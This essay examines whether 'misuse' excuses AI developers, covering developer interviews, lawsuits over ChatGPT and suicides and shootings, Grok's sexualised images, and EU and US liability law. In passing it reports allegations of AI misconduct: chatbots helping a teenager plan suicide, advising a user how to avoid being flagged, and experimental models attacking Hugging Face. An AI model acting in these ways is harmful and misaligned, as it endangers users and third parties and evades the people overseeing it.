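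Developers who made general tools, far from any particular use, were especially likely to regard technology as neutral. One compared himself to a man who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to make gun barrels, and said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another engineer assembled demonstrations of machine translation from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he had built on, and thought final responsibility for the results lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for the defence industry was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the users. But his company vetted its customers, which developers of general tools did not feel able to do.

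Widder and Nafus attribute these attitudes largely to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand all of them. Widder (2023) explains in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* that modularity makes large systems manageable but also splits up the knowledge people need to foresee harm. Ordinary pressures at work added to the problem. One participant had no time in his week to think about responsible AI, and nobody above him had asked him to. Another worried that raising ethics with every customer would drive customers away. To Widder and Nafus, the translation engineer seemed to think he was stating facts rather than making excuses.

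Some participants acted on their doubts. A client asked one woman's team to track garment workers, whom she had watched on video working from six in the morning until nine at night. The team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away.

The second study comes closer to misuse in the strict sense. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven members of a project that makes free software for making deepfakes, videos in which AI replaces one person's likeness with another's. The researchers chose this project because it had taken a public ethical stand, which included refusing to support pornography made without the subject's consent. They cite a 2019 study that put such pornography at 96 per cent of all deepfakes online.

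Several members thought responsibility for a video lay with the person who made it. One said nobody would blame the makers of paint and canvas for an offensive picture. Many believed stopping their own work would achieve nothing because other programs would take its place. They also pointed to the project's licence, which allows anyone to use and change the code for any purpose, although the leaders had chosen that licence themselves. The leaders had discussed a pornography filter but decided against it because they expected people to remove it and switch to a copy of the software with no ethical rules.

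The leaders still did more than the paint analogy would require. They refused technical help to people who wanted to make pornography, and banned some of them. But one leader, who sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports, tried not to look because he wanted the reports to improve the software. Another participant thought built-in restrictions would stop many people, since only very good programmers could remove them.

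Widder and colleagues also distinguished between harm caused by the way a system works and harm caused by the way people use it. Open code lets outsiders find and criticise faults in the system, but it offers few ways to discourage harmful use, which can therefore spread. If developers elsewhere draw the same distinction, they may put less effort into addressing a harm they class as misuse than one they class as a bug.

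Neither study shows that the word "misuse" makes developers feel less responsible. Interviews show attitudes, and the attitude may come first, since someone who already feels no responsibility for users may find the word convenient. Widder and colleagues warn that self-reports may explain little about people's behavior, and that one open-source community is a poor guide to others. Widder and Nafus recruited some of their 27 engineers through existing contacts, so the sample is not representative. Both studies predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Engineers at a company that trains a model and runs the chatbot itself have fewer outsiders they can pass the problem to.

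### The "general-purpose technology" excuse

The comparisons to paint and pipe-making equipment are versions of a more general defence. Jeremy Howard, an AI developer quoted in Willison (2024), argued that the creator of a model cannot ensure that nobody will use it for harm, any more than the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor can. He thought that if creators were liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make general-purpose tools. He preferred to regulate the use of AI in high-risk fields such as health care and criminal justice.

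In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder examine the defence that a technology has uses other than the harmful ones. They find it intuitive at first but puzzling on reflection, because it is unclear why the other uses should override the harmful ones. A drain cleaner that poisons the river is still harmful even if it also removes rust. They conclude that the defence is persuasive in some circumstances but not others, identify six factors that explain the difference, and use them to analyse generative AI.

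Separately from those six factors, the table compares a chatbot with the products in the analogies on three points that affect what a maker could do about harm.

| Product | Can the maker see what people do with it? | Can the maker cut off a harmful user? | Does the product compose the harmful material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | No | No | No |
| Word processor on the user's own computer | Usually not | Usually not | No |
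| AI model that anyone can download | No | No | Yes |
| Chatbot that the developer hosts | To a large extent | Yes | Yes |

The hosted chatbot differs from paint on every point. If a user asks for 200 blackmail letters, each suited to a different victim, the company's computers receive the request, the company's model writes the letters, and the company can close the account. The engineer with the pipe-making equipment has no such opportunity.

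A model that anyone can download is more like paint, because the developer cannot see or stop what people do with it. But the developer chose to release it in that form, just as the deepfake project's leaders chose their licence. Lack of control alone therefore does not excuse the developer, who has to defend the decision to give up control. There may be a good defence, for instance that outsiders can study an open model for faults, or that wide access can keep a few companies from controlling the technology.

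Generality also makes it harder to know who will do harm. One of Widder and Nafus's participants knew his current clients but doubted that he could keep track of 10,000. But a company can know that some of its customers will do harm without knowing which ones. If one user in 100,000 wants to write blackmail letters, a chatbot with 50 million users has about 500 such users.

The excuse works best against the charge that the developer intended the harm. According to a commentary in Just Security, the many legitimate uses of generative AI make it difficult to show that developers intended anyone to break the law. That is a sensible inference, but a developer can still be careless with a product that has many legitimate uses. Howard's objection has a similar limit. Nobody can guarantee that a model will never do harm, and a law that demanded such a guarantee might well drive out small developers,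 but a duty to take reasonable precautions would require much less.

### Users' choices and added harm

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that the company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". This reflects a serious moral idea, that users are responsible agents and someone who asks for a blackmail letter has chosen to do wrong. If developers had to answer for every such choice, they would have reason to watch all their customers closely and refuse many harmless requests. These are good reasons to hold users responsible and to limit developers' legal duties, but a developer who skipped an easy precaution may still have done wrong.

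Another reply is that a maker should be responsible only for the harm it adds. One leader of the deepfake project thought that people had probably used its software to try to influence an election, and that they would have used another app without it. Suppose 1,000 people would make abusive deepfakes with existing tools, and a new, easier tool raises the number to 1,300. On this view, the new tool's makers are responsible only for the harm done by the extra 300 people.

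This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of a single release, but it gives an odd result when several developers reason alike. Suppose there are three equally good tools, any one of which would be enough for all 1,000 people. If one tool disappeared, its users would switch to the others and the number would stay at 1,000, so each developer can truthfully say that it adds nothing. Yet the three together make all of the harm possible, since it would disappear if all three tools did. By the one-actor test this is a structural risk, and "they would have used another app" describes it accurately. It is weaker as an excuse, because each developer's tool is part of the reason the other developers can use the same excuse.

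The reply also does not show that safeguards are pointless. The deepfake participant thought restrictions would stop people who cannot program. If so, some of those people might give up before they found an unrestricted tool.

### Do defences work better downstream?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more practical reason for looking beyond the developer. They argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that a model cannot reliably prevent misuse because it lacks the context of a request. An office manager and a fraudster may both ask for a friendly email that invites a colleague to open an attachment. If their requests are worded the same way, the model has to help both or refuse both.

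When misuse is rare, even a filter that can pick up some clues can refuse far more honest requests than fraudulent ones. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million such requests come from fraudsters, and that a filter refuses 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It refuses 900 fraudulent requests and 49,950 honest ones, so about 98 per cent of its refusals are errors. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences at the places where attackers use what the model has written. Email scanners and lists of dangerous links can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

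*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, develops this view. It accepts that training a model to refuse can deter casual attackers. Giving the model more context might help it judge intentions, but would also create new opportunities to steal personal data. The paper opposes confining powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and partly because such limits would concentrate power. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the Institute's later defence of this position, calls such restriction brittle because it relies on one chokepoint, and recommends defences throughout society instead.

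The argument is convincing for phishing, but less so for harm that is hard to catch after the content is made. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* agrees that refusals and filters are only modestly effective, and that sophisticated users can turn to open models with no restrictions. But it adds that people can spread malicious content through existing channels, and that nobody can reliably detect much of it. An email scanner can stop a fraudulent message before anyone reads it, but by the time a platform finds a nonconsensual sexual image, the victim's classmates may already have seen it. Stopping even casual users from making such images would therefore do considerable good.

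The argument is also about the information available to a model, and a company that hosts a model can see more. It may have a customer's account history and payment details, and it can notice 200 nearly identical requests in an afternoon. A developer that hosts its own model may therefore have context that the model lacks.

Even where defences work best downstream, developers may still share responsibility. Widder suggests specifying who is responsible for each ethical task at each stage of building a system, and helping people who each hold part of the relevant knowledge to share it. Under such an arrangement, an email provider could scan messages while the developer looked for bulk abuse and warned the provider about new methods. The warning would be a partial duty of the kind Custers and colleagues describe, since the developer would not have to stop every fraudulent message itself.

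### What a developer accepts by naming the risk

Shah and colleagues, like Brundage and colleagues before them, discuss misuse in order to prevent it, which gives developers more work. A developer that names misuse as a risk for this purpose at least implicitly accepts a duty to address it.

A developer that lists a harm as "misuse" in a risk assessment before release treats the harm as something it expects and can prepare for. That makes it harder for the developer to excuse itself after the event by using "misuse" to refer only to what somebody else did. For example, a developer that listed blackmail among the risks of its chatbot cannot later claim that nobody could have foreseen it. On the legal scale that Krueger recommended, the harm can no longer count as an accident, and a developer that took no precautions may have been reckless.

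This gives a cautious company a reason to leave risks off its list. The incentive is weaker if others judge the company by what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, whether or not the company listed the risk.

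## What have courts and lawmakers made of the misuse defence?

Courts had rules about misuse long before anyone applied the word to AI. These rules are part of product liability, the law that decides when a maker must pay for injuries its product causes. In this field, and in the lawsuits and statutes below, "misuse" has its everyday sense of improper use, which requires no intent to harm.

### Standing on a kitchen chair

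Kitchen chairs are made for sitting, but chair makers know that people also stand on them to change light bulbs. Suppose the seat splits under someone standing on it. In most American states, the chair has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design, such as a slightly thicker seat, would have reduced a foreseeable danger. Standing on a chair is foreseeable misuse, so the maker can't defend the design just by arguing that chairs are for sitting. Some dangers remain even in a good design, because an office chair, for example, needs wheels. The maker may then be liable for failing to warn buyers of a danger they might not notice. But a warning label does not usually excuse a maker who could easily have used the thicker seat.

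If a man breaks a chair over somebody's head in a fight, his choice is an intervening cause, an event that comes between the chair maker's work and the injury. An intervening cause can relieve the maker of all liability if it is extraordinary enough. A crime isn't always extraordinary, though. Burglary, for example, is foreseeable to a company that sells door locks.

Comparative fault only reduces what the maker pays. If the person who fell off the chair lost $100,000 and a jury found them 30 per cent at fault because they were drunk, they would still recover $70,000 in California.

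The complete defence is hard to win in California, where many of the suits against chatbot companies are pending. Under the state's standard jury instructions, the maker must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that nobody in its position could reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm.

### The Raine case

OpenAI raised misuse as a defence in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued the company and Sam Altman in August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people he loved. They also allege that it discouraged him from confiding in them, helped him plan his death and offered to write a note. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims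 for design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability, which does not require proof that the company was careless, and negligence, which does.

The family's case for a design defect depends on safeguards that OpenAI allegedly had and did not use. According to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the family alleges that the company had programmed ChatGPT to refuse some requests, including those that infringed copyright, and could shut down conversations that became dangerous, but never ended Adam's. If that is true, the alternative design already existed. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, also accuses OpenAI of rushing the model, GPT-4o, to market without full testing. He says OpenAI twice changed its written rules for the model's behaviour so that ChatGPT had to engage in discussions of self-harm.

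In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that, if anything could be called a cause, Adam had caused or contributed to the death by his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. According to Tangermann's *OpenAI Says Boy's Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*, the company pointed out that its terms of service forbid using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm, and said that Adam had broken them by using it while underage. Carrier Management (2025) reports that OpenAI's lawyers said the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. They added that Adam had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and about cries for help that people had ignored.

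OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's complaint quoted selected parts of the conversations, and that these parts needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. Both accounts remain allegations until a court weighs the whole record.

The list of improper uses is weaker evidence of OpenAI's views than the headlines suggested. Defendants usually plead every defence they might need, because they can lose one that they leave out. But the claim that the use was "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the answer. A company that forbids people to discuss suicide with its chatbot in certain ways, and trains the chatbot to respond with crisis resources, has foreseen that they will discuss it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* cites OpenAI's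 2025 figures, which show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of 0.15 per cent of users each week. With 900 million users, that would be 1.35 million people. OpenAI released the figures after Adam's death, so they do not prove what it knew beforehand, but such conversations were probably not rare before then.

The 100 referrals support both sides. They are evidence that OpenAI had safeguards that often worked as designed, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected danger and then continued the conversation. Unlike a chair maker, a company that hosts a chatbot can learn that a particular customer has ignored the warnings. The same facts could support his parents' claim that he got past the warnings easily or OpenAI's claim that he tried to circumvent the guardrails.

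OpenAI has a better argument in causation. If Adam would have died whatever ChatGPT wrote, the company is not liable for his death even if its design was poor. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause, with exceptions such as when the defendant's wrongdoing caused the state of mind that led to it. Comparative fault could reduce OpenAI's liability without eliminating it, but courts generally judge a child's care against that of a child of similar age and experience. Few jurors would expect a suicidal 16-year-old to read the terms of service as an adult customer might.

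### When the user attacks other people

The suits over mass shootings come closer to misuse in the AI researchers' sense, since the user meant to do harm. The plaintiffs had no dealings with the chatbot, so they never agreed to its terms of service and nobody can accuse them of misusing it.

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University (FSU). Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, then a student there, with the murders. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI and Ikner, and other suits followed. Her lawyers allege that Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning imminent harm. They say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged, and that ChatGPT should have refused to take part and alerted a person who could decide whether to involve the police, according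 to FlaglerLive's *Victim's Family Alleges in Lawsuit that FSU Shooter Was 'Co-Conspiring' with ChatGPT*. OpenAI has replied that the chatbot gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and did not promote harmful activity, according to EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026).

OpenAI asked the Florida federal court to dismiss the claims in a series of filings, according to the legal news service Law360. In September it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Curley, 2026). In October it argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one (Field, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI moved to dismiss those too, arguing that established law does not recognise them, as Mathur-Ashton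 (2026) reported in late November. Joshi's side has answered that the First Amendment's protection of free speech cannot shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The argument about factual information has some support in case law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopaedia to identify mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. The judges worried that people would publish less if they had to guarantee the truth of everything they published. A chatbot that explains how a gun works does something similar to the encyclopaedia, and nearly everyone who asks has a lawful reason.

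But the encyclopaedia's publisher sold every reader the same pages without knowing who was reading. ChatGPT writes each answer for one person and can take account of what that person has already written. The plaintiffs object to the whole series of conversations more than to any single fact. Their claim is about design, and it could succeed even if every answer was accurate and harmless by itself.

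OpenAI's argument about duty is also strong, because American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known exception is for psychotherapists, who in California may have to protect a person whom a patient has seriously threatened. This exception matters in a second group of suits, over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people.

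OpenAI says it could not have known in the Florida case, but in the Canadian case it knew something. Its safety system had flagged Van Rootselaar's account for conversations about gun violence, and the company had closed the account in June 2025. The plaintiffs allege that two employees considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). OpenAI replies that the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Van Rootselaar then used a second account, where ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid being flagged, according to a Mother Jones report cited in Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. If that report is accurate, it will be hard to blame the user alone for evading the safeguards.

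In November 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge suits. It argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, and that ChatGPT is a changing online service rather than a fixed, tangible product. It also denied having a psychotherapist's duty to warn (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The company noted that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. That bears on whether anyone could have warned the right people, but less on whether ChatGPT should have responded to violent fantasies as it allegedly did.

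A broad duty to report would have drawbacks. Suppose one in every million users who write about violence intends an attack, and a screening system catches every attacker but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. The company would report about 1,000 innocent people to the police for each attacker. People in distress might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought it would report them. The plaintiffs can reply that a duty could begin only after a trained employee has read the conversations and found the threat credible.

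### What judges have decided

No ruling reported up to early December 2026 decides whether a user's misuse excuses OpenAI. A judge considering a motion to dismiss asks whether the plaintiffs would have a valid claim if their allegations were true. Plaintiffs who defeat the motion must still prove those allegations.

The closest thing to a precedent comes from a suit against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the family's claims proceed and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The parties later settled, so no jury considered whether the design was defective.

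Rulings about OpenAI have mostly been procedural. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated twelve cases, including the Raines', in which the plaintiffs call ChatGPT unreasonably dangerous, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April a federal judge let a suit on behalf of Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate continue alongside a state case on behalf of his mother's estate. Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The judge reasoned that the allegations differed enough because a design that encourages harm to others doesn't necessarily encourage self-harm, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. In another case that month, a judge ordered an alleged stalker's account to stay blocked while a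 woman's suit continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge conversations, with limited redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons. She said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She gave this as a reason for making the evidence public and did not rule on what it proves. A hearing on OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia was set for 17 December.

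If the Florida suits reach a jury, the gunman's guilt may not reduce OpenAI's share of the damages. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a shop's car park, the Florida Supreme Court refused to let the careless defendants shift part of the damages to the man who fired deliberately. It reasoned that they should not pay less because of the crime they should have guarded against. Florida's legislature has since changed the rule for property owners, and nobody yet knows how a court would treat a chatbot company.

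### Suits about what the company promised

State attorneys general are suing OpenAI on grounds that depend much less on how any user behaved. Eight of them filed separate suits on 14 October 2026, following one by Florida in June. Their main charge is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states point to guardrails that are easy to bypass, and to models that flatter users and imitate human emotion. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, describe the suits as using consumer law to attack the design of the products.

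In the Raine case, a jury would have to decide what caused one death. A state that sues over misleading claims can compare what the company told parents with what it knew. OpenAI could reply that no reasonable person takes a promise of safety to cover every customer who deliberately evades its safeguards. But the dispute would be about OpenAI's own statements, and a user's breach of the terms of service would not make them true.

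### Who was responsible for Grok's images?

In the last days of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the altered pictures in public replies. Many showed women in bikinis or underwear, and some showed children. In early January, Musk and X's safety team warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

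The warning was partly reasonable, since a person who asks for such a picture of a classmate does something wrong. But comparing the request to an upload leaves out xAI's part. Someone who uploads a picture already has it, whereas here the company's model made the picture on the company's computers, and its account then published it.

Regulators concentrated on the company, without having to decide that users were blameless. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into whether X had met its duties to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January, into whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing the images.

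The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had unsuccessfully sued in 2023, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. With an AI tool's help, the group classified a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted, then scaled up the result. About 65 per cent of the sample counted as sexualised. Around 100 images in the sample appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. Because that number is so small, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

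The group's definition of "sexualised" matters more than sampling error. The category included people in swimwear, and the group did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests. The 3 million include pictures that harmed nobody, such as pictures of invented people, so the number is not an estimate of crimes or victims. But if only one in a hundred showed a real person who had not agreed to it, that would still be 30,000 pictures in eleven days.

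X first restricted the image tools to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Journalists could still obtain some such images afterwards. But the company had made Grok's design safer within about two weeks of the outcry, which makes it difficult to argue that only users could have prevented the harm.

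### Foreseeable misuse in European law

The European Union's AI Act covers foreseeable misuse, which it defines as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Once the relevant duties apply, developers of high-risk systems will have to identify the risks of such misuse, reduce them, and tell deployers about them. Many systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit are high-risk. A general chatbot usually is not, so these duties would not necessarily cover a case like Adam Raine's.

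The new Product Liability Directive will reach further in one respect, since it covers all software, including AI. It applies, through the national laws of the member states, to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. Under the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse by children or by users who lose concentration.

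The directive also treats the injured person's fault differently from a third party's actions, the two things a company is most likely to blame. If the injured person's fault and a defect together cause the damage, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. If a third party contributes to damage caused by a defect, the company still owes the victim the full amount, although it may be able to recover some of it from the third party. For example, if a hacker exploits a security flaw in a product and destroys someone's data, the company owes that person as much as it would have without the hacker's involvement.

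The dismissed administrator in the hospital example would be such a third party. But the hospital could not claim against the developer under the directive, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data not used professionally. A patient hurt because doctors could not see the records might have a claim, if they could show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

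### "The AI did it"

A California law, AB 316, bars a different defence. Since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer of the hospital's agent could not escape liability by showing that the agent deleted the live records on its own.

AB 316 prevents a company from blaming the AI system for harm, but it still allows the misuse defence. Defendants may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so the developer could point to the administrator's order or to the password that the hospital forgot to cancel.

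California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over alleged harm with no outside user to blame. According to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, he alleges that OpenAI tested experimental models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, and that in July 2026 they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI replied that it had acted thoroughly and openly to understand and correct the models' behaviour, and that the suit singled it out for a problem all the major laboratories face. This appeal to an industry-wide problem differs from a misuse defence, and by itself it does not show that the precautions were adequate.

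### Bills that would limit liability

Some legislators want to protect developers further. An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill covers cases where somebody uses a model to make a biological or chemical weapon. A developer would qualify for this protection if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic, a rival developer, opposed it.

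On the legal scale Krueger recommended, this would excuse negligence but not recklessness. A developer that never thought to test for a danger could be better protected than one that found the danger and released the model anyway. The threshold would also mean that a negligent developer might have to compensate the victims of an attack that injured 99 people, but owe nothing if the same attack injured 100.

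The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, is narrower. It would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work, provided that the developer publishes technical details about the model and the instructions that govern it. The professional would remain responsible to the client. This arrangement is fairer than relying on a notice in a companion app, because a doctor can act on a published error rate. A 2025 bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would instead classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn.

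Supporters of limits on liability share Jeremy Howard's worry that it would leave general-purpose tools to big companies, and add that one enormous award could bankrupt a developer that had taken sensible care. Juries also judge safeguards after a disaster, when the danger looks more obvious than it did before. A legislature can set clear standards in advance and protect companies that meet them from liability.

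Opponents reply that a company can publish a safety report without making its product safe. Liability gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no statute mentions, which matters when the technology changes faster than the law. If the developer does not pay, the victims usually bear the loss, because a person who commits a massacre rarely has the money to compensate them. The fear of ruinous awards is a good argument for compulsory insurance or a cap on damages, but a weaker one for complete immunity, especially if a company can earn that immunity by publishing documents.

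### An excuse, or a hazard to design against?

For ordinary products, the law treats foreseeable misuse mainly as a hazard the maker should design against. Misuse partly excuses the maker when the injured person was careless, and fully excuses it only when the misuse was so unusual that a reasonable maker would not have planned for it. By that standard, OpenAI would struggle to persuade a court that a distressed teenager's conversations about suicide were unforeseeable, though it might still win on causation.

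The company's more promising arguments come at an earlier stage. If ChatGPT is not a product, if OpenAI owed the victims no duty, or if the First Amendment protects the chatbot's answers, a court may never ask whether anyone could have foreseen the misuse. European courts will be less able to dismiss a claim on the first ground, because the new directive defines software as a product. But the directive's preamble excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book, so they will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is part of the software or just information.

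## What is missed by looking only at the last human decision?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that discussions of AI risk tended to focus on the last step before the harm, much as courts mostly ask what one person or company should have done differently. Someone who investigates misuse looks for the person who gave the harmful order, and someone who investigates an accident looks for the system that failed. Both tend to stop there, although the chain of causes may go back much further.

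Where people stop tracing the causes of a harm affects which remedies they propose. If they stop at a malicious user, they try to deter that user or deny them access. If they stop at a faulty system, they ask for a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of culpable individuals as typical proposals. These can help, but they assume that a change in one agent's behaviour would make the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations the risk would stay about the same despite such a change.

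"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" compares harms that arise from structural pressures to an avalanche. It may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the avalanche, because on a steep enough slope something else would probably have set it off later.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example was the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's railways contributed to it because their interlocking timetables forced governments that feared an attack to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, as the two acknowledged, so the example illustrates how a technology could cause harm in this way but is weak evidence that one did.

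### How AI could change the choices people face

Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked at both how AI can change the conditions under which people make decisions and how existing conditions can change the way people build and use AI.

Their main example of the first direction is nuclear deterrence. A country deters a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back, so it hides missiles in submarines or moves them around on land. If AI could combine satellite images and other data well enough for a rival to find most of these weapons, the country's leaders might fear losing them in a surprise attack. In a crisis, they would then be under pressure to use them first. The rival, knowing this, would have more reason to strike early too, even if both governments wanted only to defend themselves.

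If a war began this way, an investigator who looked at the last human decision would find a leader who ordered a launch. The missiles might contain no AI, and the AI that tracked the submarines would have worked perfectly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw a similar danger in cyber conflict. Many analysts worried that AI would help attackers more than defenders. If so, governments would have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis, if only to learn what the other side was planning. A government that discovered such an intrusion could not easily tell whether it was a defensive precaution or the start of an attack. They also applied the idea to the economy, where AI might favour big companies, make replacing workers more attractive, and make personal data cheaper to collect and sell.

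### The crash in Tempe

For the other direction, in which existing pressures shape AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the Uber crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a human operator behind the wheel. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. (*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* mistakenly calls the victim a passenger.)

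Commentators first blamed the car's computer vision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had disabled the brake to avoid looking overcautious beside competitors. In their account, the engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

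That article appeared nine months before the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its work. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) supports part of the account and complicates the rest.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each time it discarded its record of where she had been. Fortune (2019) reported that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. The commentators who blamed the car's perception were therefore partly right.

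By then the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour, fast enough to cover about 23 metres in 1.2 seconds. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, so the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop, even if the brakes had taken full effect at once. Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second in an emergency, so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. If braking within the limit could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car only gradually.

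The car also had a second emergency braking system, fitted by its manufacturer, Volvo, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were right that emergency braking might have saved her if it had not been disabled.

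The reasons are less clear. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to resolve conflicting brake commands. Uber said it had added the one-second delay because of false alarms. These technical reasons make the decision look less like a simple trade of safety for appearances, but they do not rule out competitive pressure. Braking violently for no reason is embarrassing as well as dangerous, and Uber got the two systems to work together after the crash.

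Another decision may better illustrate pressure to move fast. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one operator, after installing a tablet that simplified the recording. Uber called this an operational decision that let it increase the number of test cars. The NTSB concluded that the change placed greater demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard.

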